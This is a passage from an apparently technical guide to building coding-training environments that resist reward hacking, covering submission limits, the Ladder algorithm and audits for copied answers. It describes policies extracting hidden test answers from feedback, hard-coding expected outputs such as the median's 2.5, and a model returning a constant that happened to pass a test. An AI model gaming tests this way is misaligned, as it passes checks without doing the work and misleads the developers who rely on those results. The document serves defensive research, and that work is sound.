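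### Limiting submissions

A limit on submissions reduces the number of messages the policy can read in an episode. If each message gives only the number of tests passed, a limit of three submissions stops the policy long before it can work out 20 yes-or-no answers one at a time. A limit does little when messages print expected outputs, because the policy can copy them from a single message.

The software has to enforce the limit. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, asking Claude Code to run tests at most once had little effect. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes a benchmark whose harness allows only three submissions to each problem's hidden tests, a limit the agent cannot bypass. Agents can still run their programs on their own inputs as often as they like, so they can debug without learning about the hidden tests.

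Limits can also fail because of ordinary bugs. In the Avalon-M1 run, some environments regraded repeat submissions when they should not have. Zarov and colleagues added a mechanism to prevent this, and 48 environments adopted it.

A limit on submissions protects nothing if the policy can run the same tests without submitting. In an experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), agents had ten submissions and learned only that the tests had failed, but they could also run and edit the tests without using up a submission. That access was fine for the experiment, which studied cheating on deliberately wrong tests, but it would be a flaw in an environment meant to hide its tests.

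Limiting submissions also gives the model fewer chances to repair an honest mistake. Dai and colleagues' models, for example, repaired more programs in three rounds than in one. Release tokens are a compromise because they limit detailed feedback without limiting submissions.

### Releasing only clear improvements

The Ladder is an algorithm that hides small changes in a score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed it for machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see how they score on hidden data. It works as follows:

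1. The organiser chooses a margin. There is no best score yet, so the first submission sets one.
2. The algorithm scores each new submission privately.
3. If the new score beats the last released score by more than the margin, the algorithm rounds it, releases it and stores it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again.

A version for a suite of 20 tests might release a new count only if it is at least three higher than the last one:

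| Submission | Tests passed | Count the policy reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 14 | 12 |

This defeats the simplest attack on the balanced-brackets task. When the policy changes one answer, the true count moves up or down by one, but the policy sees 9 either way. The environment can release at most seven different counts, however many programs the policy submits. Over 100 submissions, the messages carry at most about 36 bits, compared with 439 for ordinary counts.

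But 20 yes-or-no answers contain only 20 bits, so 36 bits could still be enough to reveal them all. On a small suite, the Ladder makes the answers harder to guess but cannot guarantee that guessing will fail.

The Ladder's guarantees are much stronger for large datasets. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in its best released score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n examples. With an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow like √(k/n) under the kind of majority-vote attack that Feldman and colleagues analysed. When Blum and Hardt tried such an attack on 4,000 hidden labels, it strongly inflated the score on the ordinary leaderboard, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. The Ladder also ranked 1,785 submissions from a real competition in nearly the same order as the original leaderboard, so it would have had little effect on honest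 entrants.

Bertran and colleagues used a stricter version that reports only whether a submission beat the best so far. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the measured accuracy of the last improved model is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence. With 20 tests instead of 5,000 examples, the same formula gives a margin of 74 points, which is too wide to offer useful protection.

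Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically. It releases a score if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best earlier one. For tests that either pass or fail, this reduces to a simple rule. If the new program fixes f tests and breaks b, the algorithm releases the new score only when

`(f − b)² > f + b`

Fixing one test is not enough, because 1 is not greater than 1. Fixing two is enough, but fixing three and breaking one is not. A policy guessing yes-or-no answers could still make progress by changing two at a time.

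The Ladder slows honest repair as well as guessing, because it doesn't report small improvements. With ordinary counts, a policy could repair the program with three faults and ten candidate edits for each in at most 30 submissions. Under the Ladder, if each fault breaks two tests and the margin is three, repairing one fault doesn't change the message. The policy has to find two correct edits together, which can take 100 submissions, and then needs up to ten more for the last fault. The environment also has to announce a full pass separately, because an improvement from 18 passing tests to 20 wouldn't otherwise change the message.

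A training environment can weaken the Ladder in two other ways. If it resets the best score at the start of each episode, the policy gets a count for its first submission every time. If it reports improvements separately for each group of tests, more of the submissions produce a new message. In Allouah and Duchi's attacks on language-model benchmarks, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused data but not on the held-out data in 95% of trials when the leaderboard gave results by task, and in 49% when it gave only new overall records.

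### Checking programs for copied answers

An environment that shows expected outputs can also check afterwards whether a program has copied them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe an automated audit of programs that have passed a coding benchmark. The instructions for the auditing agent include this check:

1. Extract the text strings and numbers from the submitted changes.
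2. Find those that also appear in the tests.
3. Decide whether each match has an innocent explanation.
4. If the code treats a tested input as a special case, change the input slightly and run the program again.

For the median task, the search would find the hard-coded 2.5. It would also flag a correct program, because `len(ys) // 2` and `ys[mid-1]` contain 2 and 1, and both numbers appear in the test list `[3, 1, 2, 4]`. According to the instructions, common constants and standard error messages are usually harmless, while an exact expected output or an unusual checksum is more suspicious. The search would still miss `ys[1] + 0.5`.

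Changing the input catches this shortcut only if the new median differs from `ys[1] + 0.5`. The shortcut still passes on `[3, 1, 2, 5]`, where the median is 2.5, but fails on `[3, 1, 0, 4]`, where the median is 2 and it returns 1.5. The branch for the exact list `[3, 1, 2, 4]` fails on both new inputs.

A suspicious constant can also have an innocent explanation. One task in the audit required a program to move a user's notes on a book and count the notes it could not move because of a conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that returned 1 whenever there was a conflict, and the official test contained exactly one conflict. But the task description also contained the phrase "one failure", so Yao and colleagues did not treat the constant alone as proof of gaming. They rejected the program because other new tests showed that it failed to move notes that had no conflict and that a related function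 still deleted conflicting notes.

To avoid rejecting a program because of a bad new test, the audit keeps only tests that the reference solution passes. Another agent then checks that the task description requires the behaviour being tested. The audit found that 1,545 of 4,487 passing programs (34.4%) broke a requirement. That figure includes every kind of missed requirement, so it isn't a rate of hard-coding.

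Searching for shared values is cheap, but the reported costs imply that a full audit costs about $9 per program on three of the benchmarks. A cheaper version, which audits a few programs per task and reuses the new tests on the rest, found 72% of the violations at 15% of the cost. But the full audit confirmed only about half of its rejections, partly because the reused tests applied disputed readings of unclear tasks to many programs. A developer who used such rejections to set the reward could penalise honest work.

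The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements:

| Design | Value for repair | Risk of copying | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few full failures per round | high | high for the tests shown, low for the rest | may take more rounds to reveal every fault |
| Kind of error, without values | moderate, but low for misread tasks | low, unless the label says "too high" or "too low" | writing useful labels |
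| Slightly altered inputs | high | high if the program can undo the change | low |
| Fresh inputs on every run | high | low | a reliable reference solution and input generator |
| Limit on submissions | depends on the message, with fewer rounds | low for counts, high if messages print answers | lost chances to repair |
| Ladder for test counts | low, because small gains stay hidden | low on large suites, moderate on small ones | many more submissions |
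| Checks after the run | none by themselves | reduced only for the shortcuts they catch | review of false positives, and expensive full audits |
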